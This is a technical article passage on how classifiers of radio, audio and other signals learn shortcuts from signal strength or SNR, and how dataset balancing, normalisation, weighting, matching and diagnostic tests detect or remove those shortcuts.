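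*Generalizable Classification of UHF Partial Discharge Signals in Gas-Insulated HVDC Systems* (Seitz, Götz and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of normalising partial discharge signals, the radio pulses given off by small electrical sparks in high-voltage equipment. The network had to identify four classes: two kinds of defect, each at positive and negative polarity. The researchers scaled the pulses by the minimum and maximum of the whole training set, of all measurements of the same class and voltage, or of the single measurement. They then tested the network on one class at a voltage not used to train it.

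| Source of the minimum and maximum | Familiar voltages | New voltage | New voltage, after training on more voltages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 96.5% | 68.0% | 99.8% |
| Same class and voltage | 99.3% | 40.1% | 95.8% |
| Single measurement | 99.8% | 20.9% | 86.7% |

The last column gives the better of two training orders. Scaling each measurement separately gave the best result on familiar voltages and the worst on the new one, where it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A team that tested only on a random split would therefore have chosen the wrong method.

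Seitz and colleagues suggest that the network needed the amplitude to recognise pulses at the new voltage. They recommend keeping it, but only if the loss of signal between the defect and the sensor is negligible. Their sensor was in the same test vessel throughout. In a real installation the distance between defect and sensor varies, so the amplitude could be much less reliable. The test also covered only one class at one new voltage.

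Scaling by class can't work in practice because it requires the label that the network is supposed to predict. It can also add a clue to the class. Scaling to the range 0 to 1 moves zero to 0.25 in a class whose values run from −1 to 3, but to 0.5 in a class whose values run from −1 to 1. A network could then recognise the class from the resting level between pulses, which may have contributed to the 99.3%.

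When signal strength is useful but only partly reliable, a team can normalise the waveform and give the network the original level in decibels as a separate input. The team can then easily train a second network without that input and compare the two.

### Random gain during training

Multiplying each training example by a random gain makes absolute strength less informative without removing it. Suppose every type A recording is exactly 6 dB stronger than every type B recording. With gains drawn uniformly between −10 and +10 dB, each class's levels span 20 dB, and the two ranges are offset by 6 dB. The total variation distance between the two level distributions is 6/20, so the best accuracy from level alone falls from 100% to 65%. Gains of ±30 dB lower it to 55%, but gains of ±3 dB leave it at 100% because the two ranges don't overlap.

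The range of random gain should therefore match the variation expected in use. If receivers differ by up to 3 dB in either direction, a random gain of ±3 dB stops a network from relying on differences of one or two decibels. The network could still use the 10 dB difference between a 10-watt and a 1-watt transmitter at a fixed distance, which RMS normalisation would erase. Random gain does not change SNR.

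Random gain can also improve ordinary test scores. In *AudRandAug* (2023), it raised the accuracy of a convolutional network by 4.5 percentage points on spoken digits and by 2.3 on city sounds. But such scores can't show whether the network stopped using a shortcut.

RMS normalisation undoes any random gain applied to a whole example before it, so the order of steps matters. Boegner and colleagues normalise last, but one of their random gain changes starts partway through the example, at a random point. Normalisation doesn't remove the step in level there, so the network learns to handle sudden gain changes but not differences in overall level.

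Normalising a whole example can't correct a gain that varies during the recording. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) describes an adaptive form of per-channel energy normalisation for such cases. Its training data included recordings whose gain changed every 250 milliseconds by up to 8 dB in either direction. Every class had the same proportion of altered recordings, so a classifier couldn't use the alteration to identify the class.

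Networks that clean up recordings instead of classifying them also need their loss normalised for each recording. With squared error, an example that is 20 dB louder would otherwise count 100 times as much. Braun and Tashev (2020) found in *Data augmentation and loss normalization for deep noise suppression* that training on varied levels made their speech network worse until they normalised the loss this way.

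### Which differences normalisation removes

| Difference between classes | Normalisation that removes it |
|---|---|
| Receiver gain or file volume | RMS. Peak also works if the waveforms have equally high peaks. Dataset-wide scaling does not. |
| Average power of the constellation | RMS |
| Distance or transmit power | RMS removes the difference in total power. None removes the difference in SNR. |
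| Background noise level relative to the signal | None |
| Height of peaks above the average | None. Peak scaling turns it into a difference in average power. |
| Duration, padding or silence | None. Crop or trim to equal lengths before scaling. |
| Gain that changes during a recording | PCEN reduces it. Scaling the whole example does not. |
| Constant offset added to every sample | Subtracting each example's own mean |
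| Rounding steps and flattened peaks | None |
| Reflections and other traces of the location | None |

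## Giving every class the same distribution of strength

Rescaling cannot remove a difference in SNR between classes, so the dataset must give every class the same SNRs in the same proportions. In the earlier notation, p(z | A) must equal p(z | B) at every strength z, and the same holds for any further classes. The total variation distance between the classes' strength distributions is then zero, and a classifier that uses only the strength can do no better than chance.

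Equal average strength is not enough, as in the earlier example, where type A recordings fell between weak and strong type B ones. The classes can differ in size. A class with 300 recordings matches one with 3,000 if each has the same share of its recordings at every strength level.

A team that can still choose the signal strengths should use the same distribution of them for every class, which wastes no data. If the recordings are already finished, the team can add noise to the examples, discard some of them, or weight them unequally in training, preferably in that order.

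### Assigning levels to real recordings

A program can set the SNR of a real signal almost as freely as that of a simulated one if the recording contains hardly any noise. Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded six types of drone transmitter in an anechoic chamber, a room that keeps out interference and absorbs echoes. They collected the noise separately: Bluetooth and Wi-Fi traffic in a busy university building, the receiver's own noise with no antenna attached, and Gaussian noise from a computer. They combined the two as follows:

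1. Cut the recordings into windows of 75 milliseconds and keep those that contain at least part of a transmission.
2. Scale each window so that the transmission x has an average power of 1, leaving the gaps out of the calculation.
3. Scale a noise window n to an average power of 1.
4. Take an SNR from the list −20, −18, … , 30 dB and convert it to a plain ratio r.
5. Mix the two: y = (√r · x + n) / √(r + 1).

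For the "no drone" class, a second noise recording replaces x, so those examples also have a value of r, though it is a ratio between two noises. Every class is spread evenly over the 26 levels. The smallest classes have 801 examples each, about 31 per level, and the noise class has 8,872, about 341 per level. Knowing the assigned SNR therefore doesn't help a classifier predict the class, even though the largest class is about eleven times the size of the smallest.

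The formula still leaves a difference in total power between drone and noise examples. Drone transmissions last only a few milliseconds, and a single burst of 2.2 milliseconds fills 3% of its window. At an SNR of 30 dB, the average power of such a window is about 0.03, which is 15 dB below the average power of 1 that noise examples have at every level. At an SNR of 0 dB the gap is still 2.9 dB, and it disappears only when noise dominates. A network could learn that windows with little total power contain drones. Multiplying every finished example by a random gain between −20 and +20 dB would reduce the accuracy of that rule at an SNR of 30 dB from nearly 100% to about 69%.

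The test scores can't show whether the networks used this cue, because a burst at high SNR is easy to recognise without it. Balanced accuracy was 100% above −4 dB and close to guessing at −20 dB. A field test on the shore of Lake Zurich, where nobody had assigned levels or applied the formula, provides better evidence. Balanced accuracy there was about 80% with transmitters 110 to 670 metres away. When the antenna faced the lake, the simplest network correctly labelled only 55% of the recordings without a transmitter. Glüge and colleagues suggest that somebody may have been flying a drone on the far side, but nobody can check this now.

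### Adding noise to finished recordings

Most recordings come from places with noise of their own. A team can lower their SNR but not raise it. If the signal has a power of 1 and the SNR is to fall from the ratio r₁ to r₂, the noise to add has the power

added noise = 1/r₂ − 1/r₁

Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 14 dB reduces the power ratio from 100 to about 25, so the added noise must have about 0.03 times the signal's power, or three times the power of the noise already there.

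The obvious plan is to weaken the stronger class until it matches the other. This makes the added noise a marker of the stronger class. When Shim and colleagues added white noise to one class of speech recordings, their detectors learned to recognise the noise and almost ignored the voices. Every example of every class should therefore get some:

1. Estimate each example's noise power from a pause or an empty part of the band, and subtract it from the total power to get the signal power.
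2. Sort each class by SNR and pair the examples by rank, the strongest A with the strongest B and so on.
3. Give both members of a pair the same target, at least 3 dB below the weaker of the two.
4. Add noise according to the formula, then rescale the result.

The 3 dB margin ensures that even the weaker member of a pair gets as much added noise as it already had. If a pair has SNRs of 20 and 14 dB, both drop to 11 dB. This method keeps every example and gives the two classes identical lists of SNRs.

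Adding noise can leave a trace of the original difference in strength. In that pair, added noise makes up 87% of the noise in the stronger example and 50% in the weaker one. If the team adds smooth computer-generated noise to recordings full of Wi-Fi bursts, a network can distinguish the two mixtures. Background recorded with the same receiver works much better, which is another reason to record some in every session. Added noise also can't hide the echoes or muffled high frequencies of a distant source.

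### Discarding and weighting examples

Sometimes adding noise would destroy too much, or nobody can estimate the SNR of each example well enough to adjust it. If a rough estimate is available, the team can sort the examples into bins and even out the bins. Here are the 2,000 transmitter recordings from the first example again, this time sorted by SNR:

| SNR | Type A | Type B | Kept per class | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weighted count per class |
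|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 dB | 100 | 500 | 100 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 300 |
| 5 to 15 dB | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Above 15 dB | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | | | 1,000 |

To subsample, the team finds the smaller count in each bin and randomly discards recordings of the other type until the counts are equal. This keeps 600 recordings of each type and discards 800 in total. When the classes are the same size, the share kept is always 1 − TV, here 60%, so the better strength predicts the class, the more data subsampling discards. Matching applies the same idea to individual examples. It pairs each example of one class with an example of the other that has nearly the same SNR, and discards any example without a partner.

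Weighting keeps all 2,000 recordings but multiplies each one's contribution to the training loss by

w(z, y) = p(z) / p(z | y)

where p(z) is the share of all recordings in the bin. Weak recordings make up 30% of the dataset but only 10% of type A, so a weak type A recording gets a weight of 3. The weights cancel p(z | y) and leave p(z) for both classes, as the last column confirms.

The weighted data is worth less than the number of recordings suggests, because a few recordings have large weights. Its effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 682 for type A and 781 for type B, or 1,463 in total, compared with the 1,200 recordings that subsampling keeps. Weighting is better by this measure, but the weights hardly matter once a large network has memorised the training set, because each weight multiplies a loss that is already close to zero. Subsampling avoids this problem because it removes recordings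 from the training set altogether. A team that uses weights should stop training before the network memorises the data.

Neither method can make up for a bin in which one class has no recordings. Suppose type A has none below 5 dB. Calculating its weight there would require dividing by zero, and if the team keeps the 500 weak type B recordings, the classifier can still learn that a weak signal is type B. The team has to either discard those recordings and accept a classifier with no training below 5 dB, or record weak type A signals.

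A nearly empty bin is a more serious problem than it looks. If type A has one weak recording, 399 medium and 600 strong ones, and type B is as before, the weak recording gets a weight of about 250, and the effective sample size of type A falls from 1,000 to 16. A quarter of what the network learns about type A then comes from that one recording, including anything peculiar to it, such as a passing lorry or a slight frequency offset.

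Bin width also matters. Equal counts in a bin from 10 to 20 dB don't help much if most type A recordings are near 20 dB and most type B recordings are near 10 dB. If the strengths of the two types follow bell curves with averages 6 dB apart and standard deviations of 4 dB, a classifier can tell them apart with 77% accuracy from strength alone. Within a 10 dB bin centred between the averages, it can still classify 70% of the recordings correctly. A 2 dB bin reduces this to 55% and a 1 dB bin to 52%, but narrower bins hold fewer recordings and are more often empty.

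### Weighting in particle physics

Particle physicists have balanced training data in this way for years. Proton collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and a classifier has to identify the kind of particle that started each one. A jet's momentum and angle often differ between kinds for reasons that depend on the simulated sample, much as signal strength does on the two benches. *Identification of heavy-flavour jets with the CMS detector in pp collisions* (2017) describes weights that flatten the momentum and angle distributions for every kind of jet. *Configuration, Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers* (2025) instead describes resampling the jets so that every kind has the same joint distribution of momentum and angle as b-jets, the kind the experiment wants to find.

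The shared distribution can be flat, pooled across classes or copied from one class. All three options remove the correlation between strength and class, but they differ in which strengths are most common in the training data. Copying the rarest class's distribution keeps all of that class's examples.

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, turned the method into a diagnostic and named it data planing, after planing wood. They make a histogram of some variable for each class, weight every example by the inverse of its bin's height so that each class is spread evenly over the variable, and train a new network on the weighted data. The drop in performance measures how much the variable contributed.

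In an artificial dataset, two classes differed in a radius r and, independently, in a coordinate z. A network with three hidden layers scored an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUC fell to 0.61 after planing in r, and to 0.50 after planing in both r and z. A second test used simulated decays of a hypothetical heavy particle into an electron and a positron. The network separated these decays from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.99, and planing only in the mass computed from the pair reduced this to 0.49.

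These results are good evidence that weights can remove a cue completely, even from networks free to use it. The conditions were favourable, though, because the simulation contained a million collisions, the mass was known exactly, and both classes covered the whole range. A second version of the particle also differed in how the electron and positron moved along the beam. Planing in mass alone left a linear classifier with an AUC of 0.63, and planing in both quantities brought the deep network to 0.53. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the small remainder above chance could be physics or a side effect of the bins.

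Extreme weights are also a problem in physics. *JUNIPR* (2018), which describes a network that models how jets form, warns that a few events with very large weights can overpower the rest. It had to discard the roughly 0.1% of its jets with weights above 100. For the same reason, *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (2017) restricted jets to a narrow range of momentum and mass before weighting them. In a radio dataset, this would mean limiting every class to the SNRs that all classes share.

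### Matching in COVID-19 voice recordings

The largest test of matching comes from a British study of whether a computer can detect COVID-19 from a person's voice. By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that it could. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues collected recordings of coughs, breaths and a spoken sentence from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

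The nuisance variable here is not signal strength but whether a person had symptoms. Volunteers came from two programmes. One mainly tested people who already felt ill or had been in contact with a case, and the other tested a random sample of the population. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the counts for the first 37,018 usable submissions:

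| Programme | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on suspicion | 13,035 | 962 |
| Random survey | 164 | 22,857 |

A classifier that could tell from a recording which programme a person came from would be right about infection 97% of the time. Recruitment had also inflated the correlation between symptoms and infection, which was 0.66 among the volunteers, compared with an estimated 0.15 in the general population.

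On a random split with different people in training and testing, the best network reached an AUC of 0.85, similar to the results in the earlier papers. Coppock and colleagues then built a matched test set. They grouped people by programme, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma, and kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in every group. The same network had an AUC of 0.62 on this set.

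Pigoli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the questionnaire data without the audio, which serves as a nuisance-only baseline. It scored 0.95 on a random split, well above the 0.80 of their audio classifier. On matched data, the baseline scored 0.59 and the audio classifier scored 0.60. The baseline's 0.59 reflects the approximate nature of matching in bands. Ages still varied within each band, and the questionnaire included symptoms, such as fever, that the matching left out.

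Matching greatly reduced the amount of data. Matching on the programme alone can keep at most 962 + 164 = 1,126 people per class, and the two classes together make up 6% of the 37,018 submissions. Coppock and colleagues' matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. Their matched training set had 2,599 of each, but they had to leave the programme out of the matching to get that many.

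Training on matched data changed little. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.64 on the matched test set and fell from 0.62 to 0.60 on matched recordings from later months. Perhaps the voices contain almost no sign of infection beyond the symptoms, in which case no training set could have helped. But the matched training set was also much smaller than the full one and still contained the difference between programmes. The study is therefore strong evidence that matching exposes an inflated score, and little evidence about whether training on matched data produces a better classifier.

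Even 0.62 may be too high. Coppock and colleagues estimated in two ways how much of it came from factors they had not measured, such as the room in which people recorded themselves. Both estimates suggested that such factors contributed, but neither was conclusive. Nobody had matched the recordings on loudness or background noise. Both teams advise planning for this during recruitment. Pigoli and colleagues point out that few people with symptoms and a negative result took part, a gap that monitoring could have revealed in time to invite more of them.

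### Several sources

Large datasets often combine recordings from several laboratories, which can create a correlation between strength and type that is absent within each laboratory. Suppose two laboratories each record both transmitter types, and within each laboratory, strength is independent of type. In the first, 80% of the recordings are strong and 90% are of type A. In the second, 20% are strong and 10% are of type A. If each contributes 1,000 recordings, 74% of all type A recordings are strong but only 26% of type B recordings are, so a classifier that labels strong recordings A and weak ones B is right 74% of the time. To prevent this correlation, both laboratories need the same mix of types or the same mix of strengths.

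Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this problem in datasets for training robots. Such a dataset combines many smaller ones, each with its own tasks, rooms and camera positions. For two equally large sources that have no tasks and no camera positions in common, they derive a measure of how closely task and camera are linked:

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

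C is the total variety within the sources, in bits. It is the sum of the entropy of the tasks and the entropy of the camera positions in each source, added up over all sources. If each source has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the measure is 1, which means a perfect link. If each source has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33.

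The formula makes variety look more effective than it is. The camera position still identifies the source with certainty, which always gives exactly one bit of information about the task. Variety only increases the total that the measure compares that bit to. Overlap, meaning tasks and camera positions that occur in both sources, does remove the information.

Their experiments support overlap more directly. They trained a robot arm on one task filmed from one position and a second task filmed from another. When they asked for the second task while filming from the first position, the robot often carried out the first task, and it succeeded in only 20% of these trials. Adding recordings of a third task filmed from both positions raised success to 75% and eliminated the confusion between tasks. Generating artificial views of the original recordings from the other position instead raised success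 to 55%.

The third task worked as a bridge, although the dataset still had no example of the second task from the first position. A radio team that can't bring its type A units to the second laboratory might get some of the same benefit by recording a third type in both laboratories. Recording the missing combinations is safer, though, because a result from one robot arm may not apply to radios.

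Adding variety did harm when the conditions differed by task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own positions, and success in swapped trials fell to zero. Using ten distances instead of two in the transmitter dataset would have the same effect if every unit stayed at its own distance. Each source should include all the conditions, in the same proportions for every class.

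### Balancing compared with changes to training

A team can also change the training instead of the data, so that the network ignores the nuisance variable. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares the two approaches on three sets of images in which 95% of the training examples followed the shortcut. In the first, the networks had to separate low digits from high ones, and most low digits had thin strokes. In the second, they had to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and the diagnosis correlated with the patient's sex. In the third, they had to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The researchers created the shortcut in the eye scans by filtering out a band of fine detail, so it is the closest of the three to a difference in signal strength.

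The program rebalanced the data by oversampling, repeating examples of the rare combinations until all combinations were equally common. With a 95 to 5 split, each rare example appears on average 19 times as often as a common one, so the effect is similar to giving the rare examples more weight. The adversarial method, like the one Shen and colleagues used against receiver differences, penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the nuisance variable from the network's features. The other methods split the features into one group for the diagnosis and one for the nuisance variable, and penalise any statistical dependence between the groups, measured by distance correlation or an estimate of mutual information.

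The table gives the AUROC on test images in which the correlation was inverted, so that 95% of them contradicted the shortcut:

| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% |

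Rebalancing alone achieved most of the possible gain. On the X-rays it also raised the score on balanced test images from 79% to 88%, so the network had become better at finding the disease as well as less biased. Adding the distance-correlation penalty made a visible difference only on the eye scans, where the scores for rebalancing alone varied by 9 points between runs. The mutual-information method did about as well without rebalancing, but it took 501 minutes to train on the digits, while rebalancing took one.

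Networks trained with rebalancing still encoded the nuisance variable. Using only the features meant for the main task, a simple classifier could correctly identify the stroke thickness for 84% of the digits and the presence or absence of the filter for 80% of the eye scans, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the distance-correlation penalty lowered these figures to 52% and 55%. The networks of Persons and colleagues also encoded SNR, although it was not useful for their task. This information is harmless while the last layer does not use it, but retraining that layer later on unbalanced data could bring the shortcut back.

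All these methods require the team to know and label the nuisance variable, and all depend on the 5% of recordings that are exceptions. If every type A recording were strong and every type B recording weak, there would be nothing to oversample, and a penalty that removed all trace of strength would also remove all trace of type. For a known nuisance variable, balancing should come first because it takes little work and is easy to check. A penalty could then be added.

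Partly balancing a dataset is less reliable than balancing it fully. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested methods that pick a small, informative part of a dataset without knowing the nuisance variable. They measured the remaining bias as the largest value of p(z | y) / p(z), the inverse of the weight defined above. This value is 1.67 for the 2,000 transmitter recordings and 1 for a balanced dataset. Some methods lowered it by favouring difficult examples, which often contradict the shortcut but may just be bad pictures. But the classifiers trained on those subsets were not reliably more accurate on their worst combination of class and background.

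### Objections to balancing

Balancing strength doesn't remove other cues. In Chang's artificial data, for example, planing in r left z untouched. Balancing each cue separately isn't enough either. Suppose half the recordings of each type are strong, and that strong type A and weak type B recordings come from receiver 1, while the rest come from receiver 2. Each type is then split evenly between the receivers, so neither strength nor receiver predicts the type on its own, but a classifier that uses both can identify the type of every recording.

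The remedy is to balance combinations, but their number grows quickly. Five SNR bins, three receivers and four kinds of background make 60 combinations, and each needs examples of every class. The COVID-19 study had up to 256 groups in each age band. This growth is the main reason to prefer assignment by design. A program that draws SNR, gain and background independently for each example, regardless of class, balances all their combinations at once, apart from chance differences that shrink as the dataset grows.

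The network may also learn nothing from the weakest examples. In the drone dataset, accuracy dropped steeply below −12 dB, and the four levels below that point hold 15% of the examples. When the waveform is unreadable, the network can reduce its training error only by using some other cue that still predicts the class. A team can reasonably remove examples below a minimum SNR, provided the minimum is the same for every class. Discarding the examples that a trial network gets wrong would be a mistake, because the harder classes would lose more of their weak examples and end up with stronger signals on average.

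Some classes are harder to recognize than others at the same SNR. Glüge and colleagues found that two of their transmitters, one from DJI and one from Futaba, were harder to separate from noise than the other four. Giving such classes a few extra decibels to make all classes equally easy restores the signal-strength shortcut, just as equal Eb/N0 does for modulation schemes with different numbers of bits. Unequal accuracy at equal SNR is a property of the signals, and the team should report accuracy for each class and SNR level.

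Balancing the dataset removes useful evidence if type B transmitters really are usually far away where the classifier will work. This is the most serious objection to balancing, but the team can add the evidence afterwards. Suppose a network trained on balanced data gives a weak recording a 60% probability of being type A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If nine out of ten weak recordings at the site are type B, the odds become 1.5 × 1/9, or about 0.17, and the probability falls to 14%. This works if the network's probabilities are accurate and recordings of a given type and strength look the same at the site as in training. When the site changes, the team only has to change the factor of 1/9, without retraining the network.

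Testing can follow the same division. Coppock and colleagues used the matched set to measure what the voice adds when symptoms are equal. They also measured how useful the classifier would be to a health service, using a test set that resembled the general population. In that set, 65% of infected people had symptoms, as did 20% of the others in one version. The audio classifier scored an AUC of 0.73 on this set, a classifier using only symptoms and personal details scored 0.76, and a combination of the two scored 0.79. A health service could therefore get most of the benefit from a questionnaire.

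## Testing a dataset and a classifier for the shortcut

Balancing can fail unnoticed, for example when the program that assigns the levels contains a mistake or the data come from another laboratory that kept no log. Tests on the data show whether signal strength predicts the class, and tests on the trained classifier show whether its decisions depend on strength. The data tests come first because they take little compute and need no neural network.

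### Plotting strength by class

For every example, the builder measures the total power, the noise floor (from a pause or an empty part of the band) and the duration of the signal, then plots each measurement with one histogram per class on the same axes. The builder should measure the files exactly as the network receives them, because normalising and cropping can remove one difference between the classes and create another. If one class is clearly more common in any range of values, the network could use that measurement as a shortcut.

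Even when two classes have the same distribution of strength, their histograms will differ slightly by chance. With n independent examples per class, sorted into B equally full bins, the total variation distance between the histograms is typically about √(B / πn). For 20 bins and 1,000 examples per class, that is 0.08, so strength seems to allow 54% accuracy when it actually allows only 50%. With 100 examples per class, it seems to allow 62%. Examples cut from the same recording are not independent, so the effective n is closer to the number of recordings.

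A histogram shows one variable at a time, so it can't reveal cues that predict the type only in combination, like strength and receiver in the previous section.

### Training a nuisance-only baseline

A nuisance-only baseline can find such combinations. The builder trains a small classifier on the measured values alone:

1. Make a table with the power, noise floor and duration of each example, and leave out the signal itself.
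2. Choose a classifier that can apply several thresholds, such as a random forest. Logistic regression, which has only one threshold on level, would miss a class that lies between the weak and strong recordings of another.
3. Keep all pieces of a recording on the same side of the split, and give the classes equal weight in the score.
4. Shuffle the labels among whole recordings and train again, a few hundred times, to see which scores occur by chance.

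A score above nearly all the scores from shuffled labels suggests that the dataset contains the shortcut. This comparison is weak when there are few recordings. With four recordings in each of two classes, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two classes gives the same score, so even the best possible score occurs by chance one time in 35.

The score also depends on how the builder measures the nuisance variable. For example, Elabid and Arar's classifier, trained only on silence lengths, had an equal error rate of 18.8% on ASVspoof with a 30 dB silence threshold and 23.4% with a 40 dB threshold. A network can learn its own way of measuring the variable, so the builder should try several and take the best score. The silence cue also failed on the In-the-Wild dataset. Failure on a second dataset is a good sign that a cue comes from how the first was made.

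Next, the builder compares the baseline with the full network. If the baseline scores 70% and the network 72%, the network may have learned little beyond the variables the baseline uses. If the network scores 98%, it must use something else, but it may use those variables too.

A high baseline shows only that a network could use strength. The baseline depends on the data alone, so it can't show whether a particular network does use strength. The networks trained on coloured digits, for example, relied mainly on the digit even though colour was a good predictor. Adding the nuisance variable to a network's input doesn't show whether the network relies on it either. Müller and colleagues gave their networks the length of the silence as an extra input, and it brought no benefit. They presume that the networks could already extract the length from the audio, but the extra input would also bring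 no benefit to a network that didn't need it.

A baseline near chance clears only the variables in the table. Echoes, compression and anything else nobody measured could still reveal the class.

### Changing only the gain or the noise

To find out whether a trained network uses strength, the builder can change only the strength of the test examples. Each example is compared with its own altered version, so differences in difficulty between examples don't matter. *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019) calls this an intervention, and advises changing either the training or the test data, because the same change to both may leave the correlation intact. For instance, lowering every recording by 6 dB doesn't change the difference in level between the classes.

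For the gain test, the builder scales every test example by several gains, such as −12, −6, +6 and +12 dB, and counts the predictions that change at each gain, separately for each class and direction. If strong recordings were usually type A in training, a network with the shortcut will label more recordings as A when they are made louder and more as B when they are made quieter, whatever their true type.

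Lower accuracy at a new signal level doesn't by itself prove that a classifier uses the shortcut. *Spiking Cochlea with System-level Local Automatic Gain Control* (2022) describes classifiers for an electronic ear that were trained at a single input amplitude and tested from 2 to 80 millivolts, a range of 32 dB. Accuracy was highest at the training amplitude and fell at lower and higher ones, though less with automatic gain control. Amplitude could not have indicated the class, because it did not vary in training. Accuracy fell because the classifiers had not been trained at other levels. To avoid this problem, the builder can give each type A recording the level of a randomly chosen type B recording and vice versa, so that the network is tested only at levels that occurred in training.

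If the program normalises each example, changing the gain beforehand should not change any predictions. Any change points to a mistake in the processing, such as a receiver overloading or steps in the wrong order. The noise test matters more for a network that receives normalised examples.

In the noise test, the builder adds recorded background to lower the SNR by, say, 3, 6 and 12 dB. The results are harder to interpret because noise also hides the waveform, and a network that can't classify a signal may default to a few classes. *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, 2026) reports this at low SNR in a network trained on RadioML 2018, where every class has the same SNRs. Drift towards one class is therefore suspicious only if that class was the noisier one in training and the drift begins while the waveform is still clear enough to classify.

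*Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) describes a general method for such tests. The builder averages the network's score for the correct class at each level of the changed property, then fits a line to see whether the trend is larger than chance would produce. Testing for a strength shortcut requires a separate line for each class, because more gain raises the correct-class score for type A and lowers it for type B, so an average over both could stay flat.

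The same approach works for duration. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) found that a network did much better when trained on the last four seconds of each recording than on the first four. The fakes tended to have more zero-valued samples at the end, so the researchers tested the detectors by editing only the final silence.

An intervention tests only the property that it changes, so a gain test can't reveal whether a network relies on echoes or rounding steps.

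### Accuracy by class and SNR

Ordinary test results already contain some evidence of a shortcut, which the builder can see by breaking them down by class and SNR. Suppose the builder tests two networks on recordings with the strengths from the first table in the introduction, where half of type B is weak and 60% of type A is strong.

| Strength | Network 1, type A | Network 1, type B | Network 2, type A | Network 2, type B |
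|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| Medium | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Strong | 97% | 97% | 99% | 70% |

Both networks classify about 90% of recordings correctly. Network 1 makes more mistakes on weak signals of either type, as expected given the noise. Network 2 makes its mistakes on weak type A and strong type B signals, where strength suggests the wrong class. The errors on weak type A signals could also come from noise combined with a tendency to classify unclear signals as B. The errors on strong type B signals are better evidence of the shortcut, because strong signals are the easiest to read.

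The builder can also calculate the scores on balanced and inverted test sets without assembling them, because each score is a weighted average of the same six accuracies. If each strength makes up a third of both classes, network 1 scores 89% and network 2 scores 83%. If the two types swap their strengths, as in the medical-imaging benchmark in the previous section, network 1 still scores 90% but network 2 drops to 75%.

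Accuracy estimates are imprecise for combinations of type and signal strength that have few recordings. With only 20 weak type A recordings in the test set, for example, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If a combination is missing altogether, the dataset builder has to record it or create it by changing the gain or noise of existing recordings.

### Holding out whole recordings

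For a grouped split, the builder first decides whether the classifier will have to work on new recordings, days, devices or places, and groups the data accordingly. Each group then goes entirely into training or testing, with every class present in both sets. The builder rotates the groups until each has been in the test set once, and compares the average score with that of a random split. A much lower score on the grouped split, like the one Shulman found on DroneRF, means that the network recognised individual recordings.

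Joly and colleagues used a grouped split for their own recordings, keeping all recordings from one receiver for testing. Four radios took turns as the receiver, and each transmitted every modulation type. The researchers acknowledge that the test covered a new receiver but not a new place, because all four radios were in the same shielded room.

A grouped split cannot expose a difference that affects a whole class. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues describe two further limits. The number of rotations can't exceed the number of units in the smallest class. The two kinds of split also use different training and test examples, so part of the drop may come from harder examples. To avoid this, the builder can train one network and test it both on unused pieces of the recordings it trained on and on pieces of recordings left out of training.

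The method also shows whether two cues overlap. Suppose swapping the signal levels of the two classes lowers accuracy by 8 points, switching to unseen recordings lowers it by 10, and doing both lowers it by 11. If the effects were independent, doing both would lower it by about 18. The smaller drop suggests that the network recognised recordings partly by their level.

### Testing on an independently made dataset

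The broadest test uses data that someone else made for the same classes. In *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*, Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) trained two networks on RadioML 2018 and tested them on a dataset from Spooner's signal-processing blog, then did the reverse. The datasets share six modulation types: BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK and three sizes of QAM. The researchers cut each of the blog's long signals into 32 pieces of 1,024 samples, the length of RadioML's examples, and scaled every example to the same power.

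| Training data | Test data | Residual network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2018 | Blog dataset | about 20% at every SNR | about 20% at every SNR |
| Blog dataset | RadioML 2018, low SNR | about 20% | about 20% |
| Blog dataset | RadioML 2018, above about 0 dB | about 50% | about 60% |

Random guessing among six types would give 17% accuracy. When training and test data came from the same dataset, accuracy rose with SNR as usual. That accuracy may be somewhat inflated for the blog dataset, because the researchers don't mention keeping all 32 pieces of a signal in the same split.

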